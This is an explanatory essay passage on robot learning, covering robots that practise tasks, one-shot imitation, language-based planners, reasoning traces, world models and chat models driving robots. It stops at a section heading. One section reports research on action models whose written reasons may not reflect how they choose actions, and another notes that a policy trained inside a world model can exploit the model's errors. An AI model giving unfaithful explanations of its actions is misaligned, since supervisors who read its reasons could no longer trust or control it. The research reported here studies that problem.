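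The first and third rows are good evidence that the robot's own trials matter, since nobody corrected the robot during them. In the conference version of *π\*0.6* (2026), Amin and colleagues add a test in which they left out the unaided attempts and trained only on demonstrations and corrections. The robot then did worse at folding T-shirts and shorts. (It also had less data, which may explain part of the difference.)

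All this takes hours rather than months. If every T-shirt attempt ran to its 200-second limit, 300 attempts would take about 17 hours of robot time, or a little over four hours on the four robots that shared the work. The box attempts had a 600-second limit, so a round could take up to 160 robot-hours. Retraining takes about 200 hours on average on a single Nvidia H100 chip, and developers can split this among many chips. People also have to judge every attempt and put everything back for the next one.

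The robots practised and were tested in the same setting, and each task had its own separately trained specialist. The experiments show that practising with boxes makes a robot better at handling them. They did not test whether it also helps the robot make coffee, which would matter more for general intelligence.

### Fifteen minutes with an Ethernet plug

Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) presents a faster way to correct half-millimetre errors than retraining a whole VLA. The method is for the most delicate part of a task, such as fitting a screwdriver onto a tiny screw. The VLA stays frozen, and two small networks learn on the robot while it practises, with hundreds of updates per second.

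*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues) first compresses the VLA's internal activations into a short list of numbers, the RL token. One network is trained to produce the token and another to reconstruct the activations from it, so the token has to retain most of the information. During practice, the VLA proposes an action chunk, and a small network, the actor, edits this proposal using the token and the joint positions. At the end of the attempt, a person records a success (1) or a failure (0). A second small network, the critic, learns to predict this reward from the situation and the chunk.

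The actor then learns to minimize

$$-Q(x, a) + \beta \, \lVert a - \tilde{a} \rVert^2$$

where $Q(x, a)$ is the critic's prediction for chunk $a$ in situation $x$, $\tilde{a}$ is the VLA's proposal, and $\beta$ determines how strongly to penalize differences between the two. The actor therefore changes the proposal only as far as the predicted benefit outweighs the penalty. Early in practice, when the critic's predictions are still poor, the actor might simply learn to copy the VLA. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues replace the proposal with zeros in a random part of the training data.

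The person records only success, but the robot also gets faster because later rewards count for less. With a discount of 1% per step, for example, a success after 228 steps would be worth 0.10 and one after 66 steps 0.52.

Practice cut the robot's median time for plugging in an Ethernet cable from 4.6 seconds to 1.3. People steering the robot by remote control took 2.9 seconds, and half of the trained robot's attempts were faster than any human demonstration in the data. Training took two hours, of which 15 minutes was robot data and the rest was resets and other overhead. On a harder task, inserting a screw, Xu and colleagues raised the success rate from 20% to 65%.

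The Ethernet result is an unusually clear case of a robot outperforming its demonstrators, because the demonstrations included no example of such speed to copy. But the penalty keeps the actor close to what the VLA would have done, so the method refines a skill that the robot must first learn from demonstrations.

### One demonstration and no training

Generalist, a robotics company, wants robots to learn new tasks without any practice. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* introduced the company's latest model, GEN-1.5, in August 2026. Generalist trained it from scratch for more than eight months on physical interaction data from homes, warehouses, factories and elsewhere. The model takes in video, other sensor readings and language, has a context of 30 seconds, and produces movements at 100 Hz, twice the rate of Physical Intelligence's arms.

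GEN-1.5 can learn in context, meaning that it can do a new task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. A person performs the task once with a pair of handheld grippers, for 3 to 12 seconds, while software records the sensor data and the movements. This recording goes into the context, and the robot's most recent sensor data fills the rest, so a 12-second demonstration leaves room for 18 seconds of that data. The robot then starts the task immediately.

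Generalist tested this on ten short tasks, such as opening zippers and jars and taking money out of wallets. It also tried changing the weights very slightly. Adapting earlier robot models to a new task typically took tens of thousands of gradient steps, each of which adjusts the weights once based on a batch of examples.

| Adaptation | Data for each task | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| In context, weights unchanged | one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds | 59% over ten tasks |
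| One gradient step | one minute | 66.5% on a single task |
| Ten gradient steps | five minutes, about 50 demonstrations | 83% over ten tasks |

The amount of data differs between rows, so the table doesn't show that changing the weights is the better method. In some cases, learning in context did better than one to five gradient steps on the same demonstrations. But Generalist says skills learned in context are more brittle.

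Generalist did not train GEN-1.5 to learn from demonstrations in its context. The training data consisted of continuous stretches of activity, without jumps from one scene to another. The company isn't sure why the ability appeared. One explanation it suggests is that physical work is repetitive. Someone packing boxes repeats the same movements every few seconds, so a model can predict the next movement better by detecting the cycle and continuing it. A demonstration in the context may resemble the previous repetition in such a cycle.

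This is plausible, and some other results suggest that the model extracts more from a demonstration than a fixed path for the arms. It can follow a demonstration recorded in a simulator, although its training data contained no simulations. The robot also unzipped a pouch and then took money out of it when its context held a separate recording of each task, and it supplied the movements in between.

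It is harder to say how much GEN-1.5 learns from the demonstration and how much it already knew. Generalist did not deliberately include the test tasks in the training data, but it did not select them for being absent either. Eight months of training on data from homes and warehouses could well include jars. The best comparison would be the success rate on the same tasks with no demonstration, or with a demonstration of the wrong task, but the company reports neither.

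Generalist describes the process as close to reminding the model of something it nearly knows, and cites as evidence that ten gradient steps changed the weights by less than 0.15%. That figure is weak evidence on its own, because ten small steps can't move the weights far whatever the model learns. The stronger evidence is that such a small change was enough for 83% success, which suggests that the model already had most of the necessary skill.

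### A banana and a dustpan

The most striking claims about novelty come from a task in which the robot sweeps a block into a bowl. Generalist trained the model on five minutes of demonstrations by people using a brush, then gave the robot other tools. The robot used a banana like a brush to sweep the block into the bowl. When given a dustpan, it departed from the demonstrations and scooped up the block, lifted it and tipped it into the bowl. Nobody gave it instructions in words.

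The banana is the weaker case because it is long and easy to grip, and a robot that treated it as an odd-looking brush would make roughly the same movements. The result shows that the learned movement doesn't depend on the tool's exact appearance.

With the dustpan, the robot kept the goal but changed the method to suit the tool, so copying the demonstrated sweep can't explain what it did. To find out whether the method came from the original training data, Generalist searched 1,891,392 scenes for the most similar activities, and says that the nearest ones bear little resemblance to the task. But it searched language descriptions of the scenes. A clip of someone shovelling rice or lifting crumbs with a spatula contains much the same movement as the dustpan clip, but its description may share few words with it. The search makes it unlikely that the model had seen this exact task, but is weaker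 evidence that it hadn't seen the parts.

These are also selected videos of a model after fine-tuning, not results from a single demonstration in the context, and Generalist doesn't say how often the robot used the dustpan this way. They show that GEN-1.5 can, at least sometimes, use a familiar kind of movement with a new tool and for a new goal, which is the same kind of generalisation that $\pi_{0.7}$ showed with the air fryer. A stronger test would use a tool that works in an unfamiliar way, such as a magnetic wand with a hidden switch, so that the robot would have to experiment before it could succeed.

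### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think this kind of experimenting is essential. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that copying people can make a system competent at many things but probably can't make it superhuman at the most important ones. New theorems and technologies aren't in the human record yet, so a system needs data that improves as it improves. It can get such data by acting and observing the results. Their example is AlphaProof, which started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

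They expect four changes. Agents will learn from a continuous stream of experience lasting years, instead of starting afresh with each conversation. They will act on and observe their environment directly, instead of only exchanging text with people. Their rewards will come from the consequences of their actions, and they will plan by predicting those consequences.

Under the third of these, people may still provide the rewards. Silver and Sutton object to experts who judge an action in advance, such as a cook who rates a cake recipe by reading it. Someone who bakes the cake and reports how it tastes is reporting a consequence. By this standard, the rewards in both of Physical Intelligence's methods qualify, because people score what happened to the coffee or the cable. The Ethernet result also supports the claim that a robot learning from consequences can surpass its demonstrators, though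 only in speed at one small task.

Little in this argument requires a physical body. AlphaProof interacts with software, and most of Silver and Sutton's other examples, such as a health assistant that reads data from a user's watch, could run on a server. Silver and Sutton do mention that an agent might control a robotic arm in a laboratory.

In August 2026, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed put more emphasis on learning that never stops. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that learn this way. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they base their case on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. An agent can therefore only roughly approximate the world, and the best approximation depends on where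 the agent is. When it gets to a new place, or its motors wear out, it has to learn again. *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* formalizes this limit and argues that it applies to an agent of any capacity, because the agent is part of its environment.

As an example of what he wants, Javed describes people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. A fixed policy that depended on its joint sensors could not recover like this.

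Sutton also argues that animals never learn movement from correct examples, because nobody can show them which muscles to twitch. A child who hears the word "Paris" still has to discover how to move its mouth to say it. Demonstrations by remote control do give robots the right motor command for every moment, so imitation learning may still be a good way to train them even though it is a poor model of how animals learn.

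Silver and Sutton, the two 2025 co-authors, differ on how much human data to use. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Silver's company trains agents with no human data. Sutton sees no conflict in principle between prior knowledge and learning, and Javed accepts any amount of pretraining as long as the system keeps learning afterwards. The robot results so far favour Sutton and Javed's view. Both of Physical Intelligence's methods depend on a VLA that already succeeds some of the time, because a robot that never got the plug near the socket would collect only failures.

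### Does learning in context count?

GEN-1.5 loses a skill it learned from a demonstration as soon as the demonstration leaves its context. If someone shows it how to open a jar and then clears the context, it will need another demonstration to open one again. Sutton says of language models, which also adapt to their context, "Their weights never change." Javed explains that new context changes only the model's state, and that the model learned how to respond to such states during its original training.

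The 2025 paper is more permissive. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton count any adaptation from experience as reinforcement learning, even adaptation in context, if it responds to feedback from the environment. Even by this standard, GEN-1.5's one-shot learning is a doubtful case, because the demonstration is human data and the robot doesn't learn from it by trial and error. The robot does respond to feedback when it misses a grasp and corrects itself, but that adaptation is lost when the context clears, as is what it learned from the demonstration. One-shot learning therefore clearly fails the paper's other requirement, a stream in which an agent carries what it has learned through its whole life.

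A robot can arguably remember without changing its weights, because an operator can save the jar recording and load it again on Tuesday. Generalist imagines building longer tasks from a small library of such clips. The robot's own attempts can also serve as demonstrations. A robot that saved its best attempt and used it as the next example would be learning by crude trial and error, with fixed weights. But the 30-second context holds only a few clips, so the robot could not draw on hundreds of past attempts at once, the way the practising robots did when they retrained.

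The disagreement is about whether a model can form new concepts in context or can only select among those it already has. Sutton holds that concepts form when the weights change. Generalist itself describes the process as reminding the model, which fits this view. The dustpan movement would count against Sutton's view if it had no precedent in the training data, although that model's weights had also been changed slightly.

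Harvey (2026), in *Watch Once, Learn Fast*, points out that the version with ten gradient steps comes closer to what Sutton wants, because it changes the weights. Those changes last, but they too come from human demonstrations, and Generalist starts from the same original model for each new task. Physical Intelligence's practising robots learn from their own actions, but Amin and colleagues also return to the original model before each round and retrain it on all the data, because they found that this keeps the policy from drifting. Neither company has a single set of weights that keeps accumulating skills. ONA learns continuously while it runs, but only on very small problems.

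The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what a network already knew. GEN-1.5 shows a hint of this. Generalist reports that the robot improvises more when it has taken fewer gradient steps on a task, presumably because it stays closer to its original, broader training. Sutton calls the problem completely curable. He would give every weight its own learning rate, which the system also learns, so that most weights barely change when the network trains on something new. He would also keep adding new units with random weights, because a network loses its initial variety as it trains. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes a design in which every component learns continually.

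Javed thinks an existing model would have to be retrained from scratch to use these methods. A fair test for robots would be to teach one model twenty tasks in a row, without reusing data from the earlier ones, and then test it on the first task.

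## Reasoning and prediction before the robot moves

A robot that reasons before it moves could avoid some of the errors involved in learning by trial and error. If a user asks for whatever is under a plate, the robot could work out that it has to move the plate, and that tilting the plate would knock over the glass on it. A policy that maps images directly to movements has no separate step for this reasoning.

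Before a robot moves, engineers can have a model reason in words about what to do next and why, or have a world model predict the results of possible movements so that the robot can choose among them.

### A planner that calls the action model

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2 in July 2026. The "ER" stands for embodied reasoning, which means reasoning about space, objects, time and physical action. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), lists text, images, video and audio as its inputs and text as its only output, so it can't drive a motor itself. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe how it works with a separate action model:

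1. A developer declares the action model as a tool that ER 2 can call, much as a chat model calls a search engine. Ordinary software, such as a navigation program, can be a tool too.
2. ER 2 receives a request and a continuous video feed, and breaks the task into steps.
3. It calls a tool with an instruction in words, such as "tighten the light bulb". The action model turns this into movements.
4. While the robot moves, ER 2 watches the video and works out what comes next.
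5. When a step is complete, ER 2 calls the tool for the next one. If the step has failed, it can try again or change the plan.

Parada reports that this works for tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. The arrangement resembles the three-layer robots of the 1990s, except that nobody has to write a list of operators, because ER 2 can plan with any action it can put into words. But its plans can also include actions the action model can't perform, whereas each STRIPS operator was supposed to have a working routine that carried it out.

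A planner like this has to recognise when a step is finished, which is hard. In one test, ER 2 had to sort video frames into five levels of progress, from 0–20% to 80–100% complete. It chose the right level 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. In another test, it had to find the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It was right 91.3% of the time, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. If coffee flows at 30 ml per second, that is about 29 ml too much or too little, so a cup meant to be filled nearly to the brim could overflow.

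Hansen and Xu compared ER 2 with its predecessor, ER 1.6, using a real action model, a simulated one, and a person steering the robot by remote control. ER 2 did better in all three set-ups. The remote-control set-up is the most informative about planning because a person can carry out almost any sensible instruction, so most failures must come from the planner.

ER 2 can also stop a humanoid robot when someone comes close and have it resume work once the area is clear. But Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare or transport.

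### Adding reasons to old demonstrations

In a two-model system, one model sends the other only a short instruction. "Pick up the mug" leaves out that the mug is full and that it is blocking something else the robot needs to reach. Researchers have therefore tried to train action models to use longer pieces of reasoning, called reasoning traces. Google DeepMind (2025) had already built this into an earlier action model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, which reasons in ordinary language before it moves, for example when asked to sort laundry by colour.

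In *Mind to Hand*, the Astribot Team (2025) trained a model called Lumo-1 to write down the current subtask, where the objects are and roughly how the arm should move before producing the movement. After imitation learning, they used reinforcement learning to make the written reasoning and the movement consistent with each other. The model produces several responses to the same situation, each consisting of written reasoning and a movement, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

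To train a policy this way, researchers need demonstrations with reasons attached, but recordings of robots normally contain only what the robot did. Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ARC*, had other models write the reasons afterwards. They started from DROID, a public collection of about 96,000 demonstrations with one type of robot arm, and labelled them like this:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro watches the video of a whole demonstration, describes what happens and picks out the important frames.
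2. GPT-5.5 writes checks that suit this demonstration, such as whether the pot is visible and whether the gripper is open.
3. For each chosen frame, GPT-5.5 combines all this into a paragraph of three to six sentences.
4. Software attaches the paragraph to the action chunk that starts at that frame.

The result was 1.2 million paragraphs for about 75,000 demonstrations, or 16 per demonstration. In one demonstration, the robot has to put a marker in a pot. According to the first paragraph, the pot is on the left and the marker is standing near the centre, which matters because the robot hasn't touched the marker yet. The paragraph also includes advice to move closer without tipping the marker over or hitting the pot, and a note that the task is incomplete.

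A language model came up with these reasons after seeing how the task ended, and the person steering the arm may have had others. That doesn't matter much for training, as long as the reasons help predict the movement.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues then trained two existing policies on the labelled data. One of them, $\pi_{0.5}$, tended to ignore the text. When they gave it conflicting traces for the same scene, its movements hardly changed. As in the table-clearing recordings, the scene alone is usually enough to predict the demonstrated movement, so a model can do well in training without using the text.

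To fix this, they replaced about 5% of the traces with ones that contradict the demonstration, such as "Do not grasp the marker". For these examples, training penalizes the policy if its movement is still too similar to the demonstrated one:

$$\text{penalty} = \max(0,\; 0.3 - d)^2$$

Here $d$ is the average difference between the two movements, on a scale that makes all joints comparable. The penalty is 0.04 when $d$ is 0.1 and zero when $d$ is 0.3 or more. The penalty teaches the policy that the text matters, but not what to do instead of grasping the marker, because no demonstration shows that.

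The other policy, NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, didn't need the penalty because it already reacted to conflicting traces. Its language component has 8 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion in $\pi_{0.5}$.

When the robot is running, an outside VLM (by default Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with 35 billion parameters) writes the traces from the camera images, because both policies are better at using traces than at writing them. ARC therefore divides the work between a reasoning model and an action model, as ER 2 does, but ARC's action model was trained on the kind of text it will receive.

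### How much the traces help

RoboLab-120 is a simulated benchmark with 120 tasks and ten attempts at each. Every task comes with a vague, a default and a specific instruction. The table shows success rates with and without ARC.

| Instruction | $\pi_{0.5}$ | $\pi_{0.5}$ with ARC | Cosmos3-Nano | Cosmos3-Nano with ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 15.2% | 45.1% | 20.6% | 44.9% |
| Default | 28.0% | 45.3% | 36.8% | 48.8% |
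| Specific | 28.1% | 45.0% | 39.7% | 51.2% |

ARC helps most when the instruction is vague, presumably because the trace supplies the missing details. But ARC also improves $\pi_{0.5}$ by 17 points when the instruction is specific, so the traces must do more than supply missing details. Puthumanaillam and colleagues report that the traces also help the robot keep track of long tasks, react to changes and recover from mistakes.

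The gains on real robots are much larger. According to the project's website, *ARC*, the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ rose from 9.5% to 91.7%. The robots attempted 28 tasks three times each, so successes rose from 8 to 77 out of 84. The tasks included "Put the second tallest object in the bowl" and finding something hidden behind a mustard bottle. Puthumanaillam and colleagues chose them because they require reasoning, which the small language model in $\pi_{0.5}$ is bad at. On 50 simulated tasks of this kind, the gain was 46.8 points, compared with 82 on the real robots. For ordinary tasks, the rise from 28.0% to 45.3% is a better guide, and even then the robot fails more than half the time.

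It's also not entirely clear what causes the improvement. With ARC, $\pi_{0.5}$ gets guidance from a much larger model that can see the scene, while plain $\pi_{0.5}$ gets none, so some of the improvement may come from having competent guidance of any kind. Two other results suggest that the form of the guidance also matters. Intermediate text without the causal structure helped only a little. When Puthumanaillam and colleagues trained Cosmos3-Nano with and without traces, the version without them needed about 4.3 times as many training updates to reach the same success rate.

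Reasoning in words takes time, and a robot that had to wait for a new paragraph before every movement would keep stopping. In ARC, the outside model works in the background and the policy uses the latest trace available, which adds only about 10 milliseconds to the control loop. In one demonstration, a new trace arrived about once a second, so the text could describe a scene that was more than a second old. That is too old for tracking a rolling ball, though it is harmless for a statement such as "the marker is not yet in the pot." For fast changes, the policy has to rely on its images, which are newer, although it also commits to a second of movement at a time.

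Traces can also reduce some of the computation. With a trace, $\pi_{0.5}$ does about as well in one flow-matching step as it does in ten without one. The vase example suggests why. If the text already specifies that the arm should pass on the right, the network no longer needs several steps to select a side.

### Do the traces cause the movements?

A robot that writes "I am moving the cup because it blocks the plate" may be moving the cup for some other reason, even if writing the explanation improves its performance. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy chose its action.

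The most direct test is to change only the trace. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports this test on DeepThinkVLA, a policy that writes out its reasoning before it acts. The experimenters first put the wrong object's name in the instruction, which made the simulated robot fail more often. They then kept the wrong instruction but swapped in the trace the policy writes for the correct one, and this recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success. Corrupting the trace reduced success most in tasks where only the words determine the goal, while the policy can manage without a correct trace where the scene makes the goal obvious.

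*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on a driving model. The model had to choose a navigation command, such as a turn, and draw a path towards a target.

| Trace | Navigation score (F1) | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 72.1% | 1.83 m |
| The model's own, with directions reversed | 16.8% | 1.88 m |
| A fixed trace that doesn't match the scene | 11.8% | 2.00 m |

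The wrong words almost destroyed the model's ability to choose a command but barely affected the path. Lin and colleagues call the damage to the two tasks comparable, but their figures don't support that. A more natural reading is that the text controls the choices it names, such as left or right, while the images control the exact curve of the path. If robot arms work the same way, a trace would determine which object the robot picks up but have little effect on how it closes its fingers.

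A trace can also have a strong influence without being helpful. Lin and colleagues trained some models to act first and explain afterwards, so that the explanation could not affect the action. On a simulated robot-arm benchmark with 90 tasks, a policy without any reasoning succeeded 62.0% of the time. One that reasoned before acting reached 67.1%, and one that acted first and then explained reached 69.2%. Here, most of the benefit seems to come from training on reasons, which improves what the network learns from the images. (The first figure comes from another group's work, so that comparison is less reliable than the one between the two versions with reasoning.)

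In driving, reasoning raised a weakly trained model's navigation score from 63.7% to 68.9% but lowered a better-trained model's score from 73.5% to 72.1%. Rewriting the training traces to be shorter and better organized raised the better-trained model's score to 73.9%, so poor traces were partly responsible for the drop.

Different conditions may explain why these results seem to conflict with ARC's. Lin and colleagues' models wrote their own traces and did short tasks. A model that can already interpret the scene gains little from generating a description of it, and any mistake in the description can lead to a wrong action. ARC's traces come from a more capable model, and many of its tasks are long enough for the robot to lose track of which steps it has completed. Text before the action is most likely to help when it contains information the policy wouldn't otherwise have.

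Foutter and colleagues studied how training only for good results affects a model's reasoning traces. An annotator compared 200 responses from a driving model before and after reinforcement learning. The planned paths often improved even when the stated reasoning stayed the same or got worse. The researchers then trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check whether each part of a trace fits the next: the description with the image, the justification with the description, and so on down to the path. Rewarding this consistency made the policy 1.6 times as responsive as a leading existing model to rare situations that the researchers edited into the images.

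Foutter and colleagues point out that a policy can produce a perfectly consistent trace and still compute its action another way, so consistency doesn't prove that the stated reasons led to the action. Anyone who wants to supervise a robot by reading its reasons would also have to check that changing the reasons changes what the robot does. A model that acts first and explains afterwards fails this check, however well it performs, because its explanations give the supervisor no control over the action.

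### Planning with a world model

Words are a poor way to work out how hard to push a box. A world model can predict the result instead, and planning then becomes a search for the actions whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal:

$$a^{*}_{0:T-1} = \arg\min_{a_{0:T-1}} \lVert z_T - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert_1, \qquad z_{k+1} = f(z_k, a_k)$$

Here $z_0$ is a list of numbers that a network computes from the current camera image, and $z_{\text{goal}}$ is the same kind of list for a picture of the goal. The world model $f$ predicts the next list from the current one and an action. The double bars stand for the sum of the differences between two lists, and the formula gives the series of actions that makes this sum smallest.

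Suppose the list has only one number, the position of a box. The box is at 0 cm on a carpet and the goal is 10 cm. From experience with this carpet, the world model predicts that the box will move 80% as far as the gripper pushes. The planner tries four pushes in its imagination:

| Push | Predicted position | Distance from goal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | 3.2 cm | 6.8 cm |
| 8 cm | 6.4 cm | 3.6 cm |
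| 12 cm | 9.6 cm | 0.4 cm |
| 16 cm | 12.8 cm | 2.8 cm |

It keeps the best two pushes, 12 and 16 cm, and tries more around their average of 14 cm. It predicts that one of these, a 12.5 cm push, will take the box exactly to 10 cm, so the robot carries it out. If the carpet is a little stickier than expected and the box stops at 9.4 cm, the robot uses its sensorimotor loop to correct the error. It looks again, repeats the search from there and adds a push of about 0.8 cm.

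Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, does this with real images. Its encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting hidden parts of the footage. It predicts an encoded version of those parts rather than the pixels, so it doesn't have to predict details like the exact position of every leaf on a tree. Meta's researchers then trained a second network to predict the effects of a robot's commands, using less than 62 hours of recordings from DROID, the collection that ARC later labelled. These recordings needed no rewards or task descriptions.

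The researchers tested it on arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data and compared it with Octo, a policy trained by imitation. Each figure is the average across the two laboratories, with ten attempts in each.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasping a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasping a box | 25% | 0% |
| Moving a cup to a new place | 80% | 15% |
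| Moving a box to a new place | 65% | 10% |

This is good evidence that a model can learn much of what it needs from passive video and then a little from robot data. (Whether a model must act to learn about causes is a separate question.) But the robot took about 16 seconds to choose each movement, long enough for a cup on a conveyor belt moving at 5 cm per second to travel 80 cm. $\pi_{0.7}$ takes a fraction of a second. The researchers also had to try several camera positions to find one that worked well.

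V-JEPA 2 also searched only one step ahead, which fails when the robot has to move away from the goal before reaching it. To put a cup in a closed cupboard, for example, the robot must first leave the cup and open the door, which makes the scene look less like the goal picture. For the tasks in the last two rows, people therefore supplied pictures of intermediate stages, such as the gripper holding the cup.

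A model can generate these subgoal images instead, as one did for $\pi_{0.7}$ in the microwave-to-fridge task. The policy then directs the robot towards the predicted image without comparing alternatives, which avoids V-JEPA 2's slow search, but this does not guarantee that the robot can reach the situation in the picture.

### Practice inside a learned model

A policy can also practise inside a world model. In 2025, Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed this with Dreamer 4, which plays the video game Minecraft. Its world model learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded play. The policy first copied the human players, then practised inside the world model. Starting from a recorded scene, the policy chose an action, the world model predicted the next images, and another part of the network predicted the reward. Reinforcement learning then used these imagined attempts to improve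 the policy.

Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without playing the real game during training. It succeeded in only 0.7% of attempts, but no earlier system had done it from recordings alone. In a separate test, 100 hours of play with recorded key presses were enough for the world model to learn most of what the actions do, and the rest of its data could be video without them.

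Practicing in a world model is useful for robots because nobody has to reset real objects, such as T-shirts, between attempts. But the policy can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. If the world model wrongly predicts that a loosely held cup never slips, practice will teach the robot to hold cups loosely.

Embo, a company whose team includes people who worked on Dreamer, wants to apply this approach to humanoid robots. In November 2026, it announced $110 million in funding and a plan to train one model on internet video, fine-tune it on robot experience and let it practise in imagined scenes (Embo, 2026). The company has not yet published results.

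Other developers now build prediction into the policy itself. A world-action model, such as Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, predicts future camera images and the robot's movements together. In training, it predicts the next 32 frames and the actions that go with them from a single frame. Unlike V-JEPA 2, it doesn't search through possible actions. These developers hope that training a network to predict what will happen will also help it produce better movements.

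The RoboLab-120 results are consistent with this but don't establish it. With default instructions and without ARC, the world-action model FLUX 3 Action succeeded 42.9% of the time and Cosmos3-Nano 36.8%. The best ordinary VLA, HiDream-O1-Embodied, reached 39.9%, and $\pi_{0.5}$ reached 28.0%. The margins of error are between five and six points, and the models differ in size, training data and design. The 12 points that ARC's traces added to Cosmos3-Nano's success rate are more informative, and suggest that predicting images doesn't make reasoning in words redundant.

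### Chat models in charge of a robot

Google DeepMind trained ER 2 further on embodied reasoning. In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli and Martins (2026) tested a general chat model without that training. They had GPT-5.1 control a small wheeled robot with a camera and told it to find and touch a toy penguin. After each image, the model wrote a short piece of reasoning and chose one command, either to drive forwards or backwards for a given time or to turn by a given angle. All earlier images and reasoning stayed in its context.

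GPT-5.1 touched the penguin in four of five trials. In the fifth, the robot got stuck on a table leg, which it had no touch sensors to detect. When the task was to knock the penguin over, GPT-5.1 succeeded in two of five trials. In two others it never found the penguin, and in one it found the penguin but didn't knock it over.

The reasoning shows some useful physical understanding. In one run, the robot drove so far forward that the toy penguin was out of view. GPT-5.1 inferred that the penguin must be to the left, turned the robot that way and found it. In another run, the robot hit the penguin, backed up to check whether it had fallen, saw that it hadn't and hit it again.

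It also made odd mistakes. It often drove forward while the penguin was still off to one side, so it approached in a spiral. Once, it lost the penguin on its left and headed for a different one in the distance on the right.

Spinelli and Martins see this as evidence of an internal world model. The results are compatible with that, but a model could also have learned from text that things that leave the picture on the left are usually still on the left. A stricter test would have the model predict how far and in which direction the penguin will shift in the next image, and compare that with what the camera shows. With only five trials, four successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 99%. GPT-5.1 also only had to pick one simple command at a time while the robot stood still.

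EmbodiedBench tests such models on a much larger scale, with 1,128 simulated tasks that range from planning household chores to moving objects with an arm. *RoboFoundry* (Liang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test how much performance depends on the software around the model. The paper's system, also called RoboFoundry, leaves the model's weights unchanged. When a task goes wrong, the model looks for the cause and edits its instructions, stored memories and skills. The system keeps an edit if it fixes the problem in a new attempt, and adopts it as a general rule if it also seems to suit similar failures in other tasks.

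| Model | Alone | With RoboFoundry |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.9% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 60.0% | 70.3% |

With better software, GPT-5.5 slightly outperformed the newer GPT-6 Astra working alone. Many of the edits are simple. In one household task, GPT-5.5 kept trying to pick up a bottle of cleaner after being told it wasn't near enough, so the new rule was to move closer before trying again. In another, it released a star-shaped block above a shape sorter and missed, so the new rule was to hold on until the block is in the opening. A low score can therefore mean that a model lacks a few practical rules rather than the ability to reason about space.

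The rules also let the system learn from its own actions without changing any weights. They are stored in files, so they remain when the context is cleared, unlike GEN-1.5's demonstrations, which are lost.

But the headline figures overstate how well this carries over to new tasks, because the system improved itself on the same tasks it was scored on. On EB-Habitat, one of the benchmark's four parts, GPT-5.5's score rose from 64.0% to 88.7%. When Liang and colleagues set aside 50 EB-Habitat tasks for testing only, the improved system scored 74.0% on them. If those tasks were of typical difficulty, less than half of the gain carried over.

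Fine movement remains the weakest point. Even with RoboFoundry, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only 54.9% of arm-control tasks. On real robots, Liang and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to direct $\pi_{0.5}$, which controlled the movements. This combination assembled a set of nesting dolls in seven of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for $\pi_{0.5}$ alone.

Some of the remaining failures come from perception rather than reasoning. On another simulated benchmark, the success rates of Liang and colleagues' system rose from 86–98% to 96–100% when it was given the exact positions of all objects instead of having to estimate them from images.

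## What robot training does to a model's other abilities

General models such as GPT-5.5 can bring knowledge from text and images to a robot. If sensorimotor learning supports general intelligence, learning to pour and stack should also make a model better at tasks that involve no robot, such as solving a physics problem or planning a long journey.

### An experiment that would test this

A good test would start from one VLM and give three copies of it the same amount of further training:

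| Copy | Half of the training | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| General | ordinary text and images | more ordinary text and images |
| Pictures | ordinary text and images | robot camera images, with questions and answers about them |
| Actions | ordinary text and images | the same robot images, with the motor commands |

Researchers would then test all three copies on tasks unrelated to robots, such as mathematics problems. If the actions copy beat the general copy, robot data would be more useful than the ordinary data it replaced. If it also beat the pictures copy, the motor commands must have contributed something the images did not. Researchers would have to repeat the training several times because scores vary by chance between runs. A fourth copy could control a robot itself, since recordings contain only other people's actions.

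Published work only partly shows what robot training does to a model's other abilities. In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen vision-language models on robot recordings alone, and on an equal mix of robot recordings and general questions about images. They tracked the models' scores on four benchmarks of general image understanding during training. The scores fell steeply with both kinds of training, whereas they would be expected to rise if learning to move made a model smarter.

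But they did not train a model on the general questions alone. Fine-tuning on a limited set of questions can itself lower a model's scores, so the robot data may not have caused all of the damage in the mixed version. The benchmarks all involve images, so they provide little evidence about reasoning in text.

### Why learning to move can damage language

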